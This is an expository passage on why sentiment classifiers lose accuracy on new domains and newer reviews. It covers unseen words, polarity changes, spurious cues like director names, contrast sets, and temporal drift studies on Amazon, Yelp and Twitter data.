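Individual words can cause errors in a new domain in three ways. The target reviews may contain opinion words that never occurred in training. A familiar word may express a different sentiment in the target domain. The classifier may also have learned to rely on a spurious cue, which is a word that predicts the label in the training data but does not itself express the sentiment, such as the name of a successful director.

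### Unseen words, changed polarity and spurious cues

People who like a kitchen appliance may call it "a breeze to clean", a phrase book reviewers rarely need. Blitzer and colleagues point out in their 2011 paper that source reviews alone cannot determine a weight for such a phrase, so a word-count model ignores "a breeze". Collecting more book reviews won't help unless the phrase turns up in them.

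Words that occur in both domains can also mislead a classifier if their sentiment differs between the two. *A Comparative Study of Pivot Selection Strategies for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* gives the example of "lightweight", which is praise for a laptop or a camera but a complaint about a film with a thin plot. A classifier trained on electronics reviews is likely to count the word in the film's favour. *Unsupervised Cross-Domain Word Representation Learning* (2015) calls this problem "semantic variation" and uses "feature mismatch" for the problem of unseen words.

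The largest count of such differences in polarity comes from Reddit forums rather than reviews. *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (Hamilton, Clark and colleagues, 2016) estimates the sentiment of the 5,000 most frequent words in each of 250 large forums. The method starts from ten positive and ten negative seed words, such as "awesome" and "terrible", and links words that occur in similar contexts. It scores each word by how readily a random walk along these links reaches it from the positive seeds compared with the negative ones. "Soft" came out positive in a forum about women's perspectives and negative in a sports forum, while "crazy" came out the reverse.

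These two forums had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.41 across the quarter of their shared words with the strongest sentiment, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of the disagreement must be measurement error, because Hamilton and colleagues' method had a tau of only 0.28 to 0.50 with human ratings of words, although that comparison was not limited to the strongest words. The study gives good examples of words that change polarity, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many do. Product categories may also differ less than forums.

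The standard example of a spurious cue comes from *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020). The word "Spielberg" predicts a positive film review because many of Steven Spielberg's films were well received. If he makes a bad one, the classifier may label its reviews positive because they mention him. In the paper's logistic regression, which was trained on film reviews, the name of the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal counted more heavily against a film than the word "failure".

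### A worked example

All three causes can occur in one short review. Suppose that a classifier learns from 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative electronics reviews. "Compact" is a term of praise in such reviews, as Paramesha and Ravishankar (2014), in *Optimization of Cross Domain Sentiment Analysis Using Sentiwordnet*, point out. Let it occur in 60 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones (all the counts in this example are invented). A review that contains it is then three times as likely to be positive as negative, and its log-odds weight is

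log [(60/1,000) ÷ (20/1,000)] = log 3 ≈ 1.1.

A simple classifier adds the weights of the words it finds and converts the sum into a probability with the logistic formula from the first section. Here b = 0 because the classes are equally common. Logistic regression adds weights in the same way, but its weights would differ somewhat because it fits them all together.

The classifier now receives a film review: "Sony's latest thriller is compact, turgid and miscast." Sony makes both electronics and films, and in this example most reviewers liked its electronics. "Turgid" and "miscast" never occur in the electronics reviews. The table compares the weights the classifier learned with those it would have learned from 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews. The remaining words have a weight of zero in both domains.

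| Word | Electronics reviews (positive / negative) | Weight | Film reviews (positive / negative) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compact | 60 / 20 | +1.1 | 10 / 10 | 0 |
| Sony | 45 / 30 | +0.4 | 10 / 10 | 0 |
| turgid | 0 / 0 | 0 | 2 / 18 | −2.2 |
| miscast | 0 / 0 | 0 | 5 / 25 | −1.6 |
| Sum | | +1.5 | | −3.8 |

The classifier gives this hostile review an 82% chance of being positive with the electronics weights and a 2% chance with the film weights. Removing the brand name lowers the 82% to 75%, and correcting "compact" alone lowers it to 60%, so neither change reverses the label. Making both changes lowers it to 50%, which favors neither label. But giving only "turgid" and "miscast" their film weights lowers it to 9%, even though the other two errors remain.

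Missing vocabulary matters most here because the reviewer's complaints use only words that were absent from the classifier's training data. If the reviewer had called the film "lightweight", the classifier would still have been wrong, even though the word appeared in its training data, because product reviews often use it as praise.

### Is every word that predicts the label spurious?

In the example, it took a judgement about meaning to class "Sony" as a spurious cue and "compact" as a real expression of sentiment. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a criterion that avoids such judgements. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, no single word should reveal the label, because negation, metaphor or sarcasm can reverse what it contributes. With two classes, this means that

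p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5

for every word xᵢ. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. By this standard even "amazing" is a spurious cue for positive sentiment. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful for sorting real film reviews. Their point is that it is useful because people usually write it in praise, and a machine can exploit that habit without understanding the sentence.

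They also model how the imbalance arises. Suppose that "amazing" is equally common under both labels, but that whoever collects the data rejects a negative example containing it with probability r. For every positive example with the word, 1 − r negative ones then remain, so the share of positives among examples with the word is

1 / (1 + 1 − r) = 1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.4, the share is 62.5%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the share, but it does make the imbalance easier to detect. To detect it, Gardner and colleagues use the standard test for a proportion,

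z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word is uninformative. For a word with 62 positives in 100 occurrences, z = (0.62 − 0.5)/0.05 = 2.4. An uninformative word would produce a value at least that high less than 1% of the time.

Testing thousands of words at once requires a stricter threshold. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They corrected for a vocabulary of 28,000 words, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5. A word that is positive 62% of the time would pass after about 430 occurrences, and one that is positive 51% of the time after about 62,000. Very slight imbalances therefore count as artifacts in a large enough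 dataset. Even "for" and "to" were among the words most strongly associated with a label in SNLI.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a word can be informative about a label without affecting it, and vice versa. A word is informative if its presence changes the probability of the label. The label is invariant to the word if replacing the word would not change the label. Eisenstein illustrates the difference with artificial restaurant comments, each made up of a dish, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective.

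Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, and 62% of the comments about pizza are positive. "Pizza" is then informative, with a z-score of 2.4 after 100 occurrences. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" does not change the sentiment, so "pizza" is a spurious cue in the ordinary sense.

Suppose that reviewers negate half of their adjectives. Out of 100 comments, 25 say "was delicious", 25 "wasn't disappointing", 25 "was disappointing" and 25 "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" appears in 25 positive and 25 negative comments, so its z is 0 and the test doesn't flag it, even though replacing it with "disappointing" would reverse the label every time. If reviewers negate only a tenth of their adjectives, which is more realistic, 45 of the 50 comments with "delicious" are positive and z rises to 5.7. The test now flags the word, although its connection with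 praise is real.

Eisenstein concludes that spurious cues are some, but not all, of the informative words. Identifying them requires knowledge of the subject, for example that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on who acts in the film, even if the actors' names help to predict it. This definition seems better for studying transfer between domains, because how reviewers feel about sushi can easily differ from one group to another, whereas relying on "delicious" fails only if the word changes its meaning. Eisenstein treats such changes of meaning as an extreme case, but they do occur in reviews, as with "lightweight", so a word can pass the invariance test in one domain and still mislead in the next.

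Negation doesn't fit either definition well. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that neither definition suits features that the true label depends on, and that spurious features of this kind are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. Removing "not" from a sentence can reverse its sentiment, so a classifier has to use the word. But "not" doesn't by itself indicate a complaint, as "not bad" shows, so a classifier that gives it a fixed negative weight will make mistakes.

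### Do classifiers rely on spurious cues?

A classifier does not necessarily use every correlation in its training data. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two ways to test this by changing the text and observing the prediction. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as an actor's name, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes a minimal change that reverses the true label and checks that the prediction changes too.

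A word-count model's weights can be read directly. Wang and Culotta trained logistic regression classifiers on 10,662 sentences from film reviews and 20,232 from reviews in Amazon's Kindle Store, then examined the words with the largest weights. Human annotators marked a word as genuine if it would, other things being equal, help to decide the label, and as spurious if it would not. For film reviews they marked 174 words as genuine and 90, about a third, as spurious. For Kindle reviews they marked 100 as genuine and 119, just over half, as spurious.

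Wang and Culotta also tried to identify such words automatically. For each sentence containing a word, they looked for another sentence with a similar context but a different word, and compared the two labels. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" closely matches "it's rare to see a movie that", but the first sentence was positive and the second negative, which suggests that "refreshing" affects the label. Replacing "Spielberg" with "Kevin" in a similar context did not change the label. A second classifier used these comparisons, along with the quality of the matches, to predict whether annotators had judged a word spurious or genuine. Given one word of each kind, it ranked them correctly about 78% of the time for film reviews and 66% for Kindle reviews. When it was trained only on words from the other dataset, the figures were 74% and 70%.

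They then removed words from the sentiment classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious, and measured AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random positive sentence above a random negative one. On sentences where a cue pointed the wrong way, such as a complaint about a Spielberg film, AUC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews. It fell by about 20 points on sentences where the cue pointed the right way. Those sentences were more numerous, so AUC on the two groups combined gradually declined.

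Ordinary training keeps spurious cues because they help more often than they hurt in the source domain. Wang and Culotta tested each sentiment classifier only on text from its own dataset, so their experiment does not show whether removing these cues would help in another domain.

Transformers have no fixed weight for each word, but they can pick up spurious cues too. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined the vectors trained classifiers use to represent words and found that spurious correlations cause unrelated words to cluster together. For example, a director's name that appears mostly alongside praise could end up close to words such as "wonderful".

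### What happens when people edit the reviews

The best-known sensitivity test for reviews comes from Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set consists of a test example and one or more slightly altered versions, usually with a different correct label. Three annotators took 488 IMDb test reviews and changed each just enough to reverse its sentiment while keeping it coherent and factually consistent. In one review, the only changes were from "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and from "quite sick" to "quite happy". The annotators wrote the edits without consulting a model, so that the set would not target any particular model's weaknesses.

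BERT, trained on unedited reviews, labelled 93.8% of the originals correctly but only 84.2% of the edited versions. Members of the research team who had not written the edits scored almost as well on the edited versions (93.9%) as on a sample of at least 100 originals (94.3%).

BERT labelled both versions correctly in 77.8% of the pairs. Given its accuracy on each version, this means that it got one version right and the other wrong in nearly all of the remaining 22%. The two versions have opposite labels, so in roughly one pair in five, an edit that reversed the meaning for a human reader did not change BERT's prediction.

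In these cases, something in the unchanged text must have outweighed the edit. It could have been a spurious cue, such as an actor's name or a word typical of a genre, or an opinion that the editors left in place, such as the remark that the film "got a bad review in the paper", which appears in both versions of the review quoted above. The result shows that BERT responded too weakly to the edited words, but not which words it relied on instead.

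A high score on the contrast set also does not demonstrate that a model understands context, because a classifier that only counted sentiment words could do well too. Every edit reversed the label, and the published examples do this largely by replacing one sentiment word with another. Gardner and colleagues (2021) applied their z-test to the same edited reviews and found that single words correlated with labels much as they did in the originals. According to their theory, editing removes such correlations only if about half of the edits reverse the label.

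Some other classifiers lose more accuracy on edited reviews. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) reports that a traditional classifier loses 10% to 37% in accuracy on examples that people edited in this way.

### Evidence that single cues matter little

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), an invariance test, checks separately whether a pattern correlates with a label in the data and whether a trained classifier uses it. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each as a short program that returns true or false for any text. *UNMASK* keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate portions of the data. A language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and *UNMASK* measures whether the classifier becomes less confident in the associated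 label.

Tests confirmed that BERT used nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa six when judging whether one sentence follows from another. For sentiment, tests on IMDb and another set of film reviews found no pattern that the model used. Retraining to counteract the patterns that merely correlated with the label did not help.

This is good evidence that common surface patterns do not control these classifiers' judgements of sentiment. It is weaker evidence about names, because a pattern had to occur a minimum number of times in a sample of 5,000 examples, and many directors' and actors' names would probably be too rare to qualify. A long review may contain a dozen such names, each with a small influence. The contrast sets leave them all in place, and their combined effect might explain why BERT missed some of the edits. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

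Frees and Pollack (2025), in *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, studied how much the word "love" itself contributes to a positive label, apart from the kind of review in which it tends to appear. IMDb reviews that contain "love" are more often positive than those that do not, by 18.4 percentage points. But many occurrences describe the plot, as when a character "falls in love", or form part of a title such as *Love Actually*. Frees and Pollack trained a neural network with one output that predicts the label and another that corrects for the unequal distribution of "love" across reviews. By comparing predictions with and without the word, they estimated that it raises the probability of a positive label by 2.9 percentage points.

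The estimate of 2.9 points is less precise than its reported range of 2.3 to 3.4 suggests, because that range reflects only different training settings. To check the method, Frees and Pollack inserted an unrelated word such as "artichoke" into reviews and altered the labels so that the word had a known effect of 25 or 50 points in either direction. Even with the output layer that did better on most targets, the training procedure they later used for "love" missed these known effects by about 5 to 13 points on average, which is more than the 2.9-point estimate itself.

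The method also assumes that there are reviews without "love" that are otherwise comparable to those with it. Frees and Pollack acknowledge that long reviews violate this assumption, because hardly any two are alike. They define the effect partly by adding "love" to the front of a finished review, which is weak evidence of the word's effect in a sentence such as "I loved this". The study makes it plausible that much of the 18.4-point difference comes from the surrounding text, but it does not measure how far an ordinary classifier overestimates the word, or how much that would hurt its performance in another domain.

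### How much of the loss does each cause explain?

No study cited here measures how much of the drop in performance on a new domain comes from unseen words, words that change polarity, or spurious cues, although a rough ranking is possible. The evidence on spurious cues comes mostly from tests within a single domain, and the evidence on vocabulary is mostly correlational.

Spurious cues probably explain the least when the domains are far apart. A cue misleads a classifier only if it occurs in the target domain and indicates the wrong sentiment there, and "Spielberg" rarely appears in blender reviews. The disappearance of such cues still increases the source drop, because the classifier loses some help that it had in the source domain. Spurious cues may also contribute to the target drop, because a classifier trained on blender reviews can exploit the brand names in them, which may give it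 some of its advantage over the transferred classifier. Cues from the source should do more harm between neighbouring domains that share names, such as books and the films based on them, or when a familiar brand releases a bad product.

Unseen words are the most likely main cause of word-count models' errors outside the training domain. Calderon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between differences in word frequency and the drop in target-domain performance, which fits this view, although they measured it on fine-tuned transformers. But the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of unseen words, because domains with different vocabularies probably also differ in what their shared words express. The measure also counts neutral words such as "countertop" along with words of praise and complaint. Pretrained models' much smaller average losses are also consistent with a vocabulary problem,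 since their training includes other text with words such as "leaking" and "turgid". However, these models also learn to use context, which helps to distinguish a lightweight laptop from a lightweight plot.

There is even less evidence about changes in polarity. Blitzer and colleagues assume in their 2011 paper that one set of weights can predict ratings well in both domains, and report that this holds at least approximately for their product reviews. If so, reversals like that of "lightweight" account for only a modest part of the loss in performance between those categories. But their features include pairs of adjacent words, so "lightweight laptop" and "lightweight plot" can have separate weights. A model that counts only single words would have to give "lightweight" the same weight in both phrases.

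Measuring how a classifier's reliance on particular words changes between domains has not settled the question either, because these changes have not predicted the loss of accuracy. A more direct experiment would follow the worked example by training one word-count model on the source domain and one on the target, then replacing the source weights with target weights for one group of words at a time and measuring accuracy after each step. The public Amazon reviews are enough for this. The order of the replacements would affect how much of the loss each group appears to cause. In the Sony review, correcting "compact" first lowers the probability of a positive label by 22 points, but correcting it after the classifier has learned "turgid" and "miscast" lowers it by only 6.

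## Do classifiers get worse on newer reviews?

Even if a shop's products and customers stay the same, its classifier will be used on reviews written after the training data. In experiments, classifiers with old training data often score higher on newer reviews than on older ones, though they would score higher still after retraining on recent reviews. These results support only part of the usual view that accuracy falls on newer reviews. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), a survey, attributes the decline to changing cultural references, memes and slang, such as "sick" and "fire", which can turn from criticism into praise.

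### Ageing and retraining

Suppose a shop trained a classifier on reviews from 2010 and still uses it in 2020. In this invented example, its accuracy was 85% on reviews from 2011 and is 88% on reviews from 2020, so it has not got worse. But a classifier trained on reviews from 2019 might reach 91% on the same 2020 reviews, in which case the shop loses three percentage points of accuracy by keeping the old one. The first comparison also reflects how difficult each year's reviews are, because the test reviews differ. The second avoids this by testing both classifiers on the same reviews, as the target drop does.

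Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, distinguish temporal deterioration, where a model's score falls on newer test data, from temporal domain adaptation, where training on newer data improves the score. They point out that most earlier studies trained models on data from several periods but tested all of them on the last one. Because that design yields a single score per model, it can show that newer training data work better but not whether any model's score changed over time.

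A single test period may also be unusual. Agarwal and Nenkova trained RoBERTa to find the names of people, places and organisations, using tweets from 2014. Its F1 was 67.8 on tweets from 2018 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019. The model was the same in both tests, so the rise must come from the tweets. Agarwal and Nenkova therefore recommend testing every model on every later period.

### Words that change polarity over time

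*Sentiment Analysis under Temporal Shift* (Lukes and Søgaard, 2018) is an early study of how review classifiers perform on newer reviews. Lukes and Søgaard trained word-count models on Amazon reviews from 2001–2004 and from 2008–2011, and tested both on reviews from 2012–2015. They found that words change polarity over the years and that this hurts performance.

The effect was strongest in sparse models, which use only a few highly predictive words, probably because each word has a large influence. If one of twenty words changes its meaning, the other nineteen may not outweigh it, whereas a model with thousands of words has more evidence to draw on. Lukes and Søgaard significantly improved the sparse models' accuracy on later reviews by choosing the words with a method they call predictive feature selection.

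These results are now mainly of historical interest because researchers rarely use sparse word-count models for this task any more. The study is good evidence that these models did worse when trained on older data. But it had only one test period, so it does not establish that a model trained on reviews from 2001–2004 did worse in 2015 than in 2005.

### Eighteen years of Amazon reviews

Agarwal and Nenkova designed their sentiment experiment to answer both questions. They drew 40,000 Amazon reviews at random from each year between 2001 and 2018 and grouped them into six three-year blocks. They labeled reviews with four or five stars as positive and those with three or fewer as negative. The models received only the first 50 words of each review.

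Agarwal and Nenkova trained a separate model on each of the first five blocks and tested it on every later block. They used only one block to train each model, so the later models did not benefit from a larger training set. About 80% of the reviews are positive and easy to classify, so the main measure is F1 on the negative reviews, averaged over three training runs.

The table gives the three most informative scores for five kinds of model. The first three models are BiLSTMs that differ in how they represent words. One learns its word vectors from the reviews alone. Another starts from GloVe, which has one pretrained vector for each word. The third adds ELMo, an early pretrained network that takes context into account.

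| Model | Trained on 2001–03, tested on 2004–06 | Trained on 2001–03, tested on 2016–18 | Trained on 2013–15, tested on 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM without pretraining | 41.6 | 37.7 | 59.7 |
| BiLSTM with GloVe | 44.9 | 42.8 | 64.7 |
| BiLSTM with GloVe and ELMo | 55.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 |
| BERT | 63.1 | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| RoBERTa | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |

RoBERTa's score rose by 4 points in the twelve years between the first and last tests, with no new training data. Training on the 2013–2015 reviews instead added another 5 points, but someone tracking only the original model's score would have seen no reason to retrain it. A model trained on reviews from 2016–2018 would presumably have done better still, but Agarwal and Nenkova tested each model only on reviews from blocks later than its training data.

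They also summarise all the tests in two scores. Let M(i, j) be the F1 of a model trained on block i and tested on block j. The deterioration score is the average of

M(i, j) − M(i, i+1)

over all blocks j after i+1, so it compares each later test with the model's first. The adaptation score is the average of

M(i, j) − M(1, j)

for training blocks after the first, so it compares each model with the oldest one on the same test reviews. Despite its name, a positive deterioration score means that models improved. For RoBERTa both scores are 2.5. For BERT they are 2.4 and 4.7, and for the BiLSTM without pretraining −0.2 and 9.0.

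The −0.2 is not statistically significant, even though that model's F1 fell from 41.6 to 37.7 between the two tests in the table. In the study's other tasks, such as finding names in tweets or sorting newspaper articles by subject, networks without pretraining deteriorated significantly. Agarwal and Nenkova conclude that pretraining helps to prevent or reduce deterioration. The evidence for this is weak for sentiment, because even the networks without pretraining deteriorated little. Pretraining did greatly reduce the benefit of retraining, from 22 points for the plain BiLSTM to 5 for RoBERTa.

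The significance tests deserve some caution because each treats ten score differences as independent, when many of them involve the same model or the same test reviews. An unusually easy block of reviews would affect several of the ten at once.

Using a better pretrained model can also help almost as much as training on newer labels. On the 2016–2018 reviews, BERT trained on the oldest block scored 65.9. RoBERTa trained on the same block scored 73.9, and BERT trained on newer labels scored 75.2.

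However, the "old" model in this comparison is only partly old. RoBERTa was pretrained on text from as late as 2019, so a model trained on reviews from 2001–2003 had already been exposed to much of the later language, which would have been impossible for a classifier deployed in 2004. GloVe and ELMo are a fairer test, because their pretraining text predates the 2016–2018 reviews. On average, models with GloVe still scored 1.0 point higher on those reviews than on their first test, and models with both GloVe and ELMo scored 3.1 points higher. Pretraining on later language therefore can't be the only reason scores rose.

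Newer reviews may be easier to classify. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) examined Amazon book reviews from 2006 to 2014 and found that they became shorter, while the share of words that help to predict sentiment rose. Shorter reviews would have helped particularly in Agarwal and Nenkova's experiment, because a limit of 50 words cuts off less of them. But books are only one category. Amazon's range of products also grew over these years, so some of the benefit of retraining may come from having training reviews of the right products, which is an effect of the shift between categories. Agarwal and Nenkova consider it hardly possible to separate changes over time from changes of domain.

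### When the share of negative reviews changes

F1 on negative reviews has another weakness as a measure of ageing, because it depends on how common negative reviews are. If s is their share, R the proportion of them that the classifier finds, and f the proportion of positive reviews that it wrongly labels negative, then

F1 = 2sR / [s(1 + R) + (1 − s)f].

Label shift can lower a classifier's F1 while raising its accuracy. A classifier that finds 75% of negative reviews and mislabels 5% of positive ones has an F1 of 76.9 on the negative class when 20% of reviews are negative. If that share falls to 10% and these two rates stay the same, F1 drops to 68.2 because mislabeled positive reviews make up more of the classifier's negative predictions. Accuracy rises from 91% to 93% because a larger share of the reviews are positive, and the classifier labels those more accurately.

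Agarwal and Nenkova also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, for the pretrained models. This makes it possible to estimate accuracy. With N and P for the F1 on negative and positive reviews, as fractions, the share of reviews that a model gets wrong is

1 / (1 + ½ [N / (1 − N) + P / (1 − P)]).

RoBERTa trained on the first block had a macro-F1 of 81.0 (about 87.5% accuracy) in the first test and 84.7 (about 92.3%) in the last. The model trained on 2013–2015 had a macro-F1 of 87.5 (about 93.4% accuracy). The accuracy estimates could be off by a few tenths of a point because the published scores are rounded averages.

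RoBERTa's F1 on negative reviews and its accuracy both rose over time. A change in the share of negative reviews would normally push the two in opposite directions, as in the example, so it can't explain this result. The model must have become better at recognising at least one of the classes, which supports the idea that the later reviews were easier to read.

The model with GloVe shows the opposite pattern. Its F1 on negative reviews fell from 44.9 to 42.8, while its estimated accuracy rose from 81% to 86%. A falling share of negative reviews could produce this even if the model's ability didn't change. RoBERTa's scores are compatible with such a fall, as they imply that 15–27% of reviews were negative in 2004–2006 and 12–19% in 2016–2018.

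By these estimates, retraining RoBERTa adds 5 points of F1 but only about 1 point of accuracy, which eliminates roughly one error in seven. The F1 gain matters to a shop that wants to find complaints, because it concerns the reviews the shop is looking for. If the shop only wants the overall proportion of satisfied customers, the difference is small.

Researchers can avoid the problem by balancing the reviews they sample. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) takes equal numbers of positive and negative Amazon reviews for each year from 2001 to 2015, and the same number from each product category every year. Neither the share of negative reviews nor the mix of categories can then affect a comparison between years. But such a test no longer reflects the reviews a shop receives, in which both change.

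### Predicting stars on Amazon and Yelp

Koh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict exact star ratings from a million Amazon reviews written between 2000 and 2013, then tested it on 20,000 reviews from 2014 to 2018. Its accuracy was 76.0% on the later reviews and 75.0% on its training data. On Yelp, a model trained on a million reviews from 2006 to 2013 scored 76.0% on reviews from 2014 to 2019 and 71.4% on its training data. Models normally do better on their training data, so the later reviews were probably easier in both datasets.

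Koh and colleagues then trained comparison models on reviews from the later years. On Amazon, these were more accurate than the old model in every year. The gap was 0.7 points in 2014 and peaked at 1.1 points in 2018. With about 4,000 test reviews per year, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so no single gap is convincing, but it is stronger evidence that the newer models were more accurate in all five years. On Yelp, consistent gaps appeared only in the later years, and the largest was about 3 points, also in 2018.

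These losses are much smaller than those from some changes of product. In the same collection, a model trained on four product categories lost 7.8 points on clothing reviews. But the time experiments cover a short gap. The old training data run up to the year before the first test, so the classifier was at most five years out of date on Amazon and six on Yelp. In Agarwal and Nenkova's longest comparison, the training and test reviews were at least 13 years apart. Their estimated accuracy gain of 1 point for RoBERTa is still close to what Koh and colleagues found for BERT, perhaps because RoBERTa relies less on its training reviews and because two classes are easier to predict than five.

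Neither experiment explains why the loss was larger on Yelp. New restaurants and dishes may contribute, and so may changes in how generously people award stars. Those changes would be concept shift, which a model could learn only from recent ratings.

### Amazon reviews up to 2023

Tests on newer reviews have so far produced a less favourable result, on a different measure. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) took 300,000 reviews from seven categories of the 2023 Amazon collection, covering 2014 to September 2023, and divided them into half-years. For each half-year, they trained models on all reviews up to that point and tested them on held-out reviews from the same half-year and on all later ones. The models predict the rating as a number between one and five, and the measure is the squared difference from the true rating, averaged so that each star level counts equally.

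All 19 models had a larger squared error on later reviews, by between 0.043 and 0.128. For example, a small recurrent network with one of the lowest errors went from 0.68 to 0.80. The square roots of these figures give a typical error of 0.82 stars on reviews from the time of training and 0.89 stars on later ones.

These averages reflect both ageing and the amount of training data. A model trained up to June 2014 contributes 19 later tests and one trained up to June 2023 contributes one, so most of the later tests come from models with few training reviews. Comparing each model only with itself avoids this problem, and among the models trained up to June 2020, the error was still higher on later reviews in all 19 cases, by 0.066 to 0.102.

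This seems to contradict the rising scores in the older studies, possibly because the comparisons start at different points. Agarwal and Nenkova first tested each model on the block after its training period, so they could not see any immediate loss. Holzinger and Colletti start with reviews from the same half-year as the newest training data, and many of these reviews may discuss the same products and events as that data. Of their 19 models trained up to June 2023, 18 did worse on reviews from the following few months. Some of the loss may therefore appear as soon as reviews fall outside the training period, and grow only slowly after that.

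The models' design could also matter. Holzinger and Colletti built all their models on frozen encoders, some with a recurrent or other small network on top, whereas the older studies fully fine-tuned their BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Among the newer models, those that fitted the training period best generally deteriorated most. The recurrent networks lost up to 0.128, while the most stable model, a frozen DeBERTa with a simple output layer, lost 0.043. But the DeBERTa model still had a higher average error on later reviews, at 0.849 compared with 0.797 for the recurrent network above.

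Squared error does not convert into classification accuracy, so the study does not show how many more reviews a positive-or-negative classifier would mislabel. The other recent sources do not show this either. The 2026 survey cites earlier work for its claim about newer text. LongEval, a series of shared tasks on how systems perform over time, had two tasks in 2025, both on search rather than sentiment, according to *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025).

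The reviews in the older studies stop in 2018 or 2019, so those studies do not show how classifiers perform on reviews that customers write with the help of AI. The 2023 collection ends ten months after the release of ChatGPT, but Holzinger and Colletti do not analyse AI-written reviews separately. The older results may not apply to such reviews if a language model makes satisfied and disappointed customers sound more alike, or if it gives reviews a clearer structure that makes them easier to classify.

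### Tweets

Sentiment classifiers might get worse faster on Twitter, where subjects and slang change quickly. LongEval tested this in 2023 and 2024 with tweets labelled positive or negative. *Keeping in Time* (Ninalga, 2023), an entry to the 2023 task, reports a baseline whose macro-F1 was 72.7 on tweets from the training period, 67.3 after a short gap and 66.0 after a longer one. Most of the fall occurred within the short gap, which is similar to the pattern in the newest Amazon reviews.

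Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, used LongEval tweets to test whether recent labels improve accuracy. They fine-tuned ten models on 5,000 tweets from 2014 to 2016 and tested them on 1,344 tweets from 2018. They also trained the same models on sets of equal size that included some tweets from 2018. On average, the models trained without recent tweets were 0.1 points more accurate. In other tasks, leaving out recent tweets lowered accuracy, with the largest drop, 4.5 points, in hate speech detection.

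Ushio and Camacho-Collados attribute the difference to names and events. A new celebrity can cause errors in a program that identifies people, but readers can usually recognise the sentiment of a tweet without knowing whom it is about. This is plausible, but the experiment's design suggests another explanation. They held back a quarter of the 2018 tweets at a time for testing, mixed the remaining 1,008 with the 5,000 older tweets, and drew the training set from the mixture, so only about 17% of the "recent" training data was from 2018. By the same calculation, the share was 22% for classifying topics, which lost only 0.8 points, and between 31% and 46% for the three tasks with larger losses. The result shows that adding a small number of recent tweets did not help, but it provides little evidence about replacing the old ones altogether.

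On Twitter, a fixed model's score fell over time, and training on a few recent labels did not improve it. RoBERTa's score on Amazon reviews rose, and recent labels raised it further. If the later LongEval tweets were harder for any model, retraining would not recover the loss.

### Date prefixes, self-labelling and recent labels

Ninalga tried to make a classifier account for time by adding the year to the start of each tweet, as in "year: 2023". A model trained this way could in principle learn that a phrase was praise in one year and mockery in another, but the effect can be weak. In the paper's example, "I really do enjoy being single", the model's output was 0.510 with the year 2018 and 0.495 with 2023. The label changed from positive to negative only because the first value was just above the threshold of 0.5.

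The full system combined date prefixes with self-labelling. In self-labelling, a teacher model labels newer, unlabelled texts, and a student model learns from those labels. Ninalga replaced the year on each unlabelled tweet with a random one before the teacher labelled it. After the student had learned from the teacher's labels, Ninalga trained it on the original human labels. The table gives macro-F1 for the main variants.

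| Training method | Same period | Short gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels only | 72.7 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| Self-labelling, true years | 72.1 | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| Self-labelling, true years, then original labels | 73.6 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Self-labelling, random years, then original labels | 72.1 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Random years gave the best result after the short gap, by about 1 point. After the long gap, plain self-labelling was best, 3.2 points above the baseline, and returning to the original labels removed most of that gain. Ninalga's conclusion that random years improve on plain self-labelling therefore holds only for the short gap. The experiment didn't include a version without date prefixes, so it can't show whether the prefixes help. The system came second of four teams in the LongEval task.

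There is stronger evidence for self-labelling on reviews. Agarwal and Nenkova trained a model on the oldest block of Amazon reviews, used it to label a newer block, and trained a second model on both. The second model can learn something new from the first one's labels. For example, if the first model labels a review positive because it contains "excellent", the second can learn that an unfamiliar phrase in the same review is also a sign of praise.

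The table shows each method's average gain in F1 on negative reviews over a model trained only on the oldest block. It includes a third method, in which Agarwal and Nenkova trained a model on the old labels, continued its pretraining on the newer reviews without labels, and then trained it on the old labels again.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Training on newer, correctly labelled reviews | 4.7 | 2.5 |
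| Self-labelling of newer reviews | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Continued pretraining on newer reviews | 1.4 | 0.3 |

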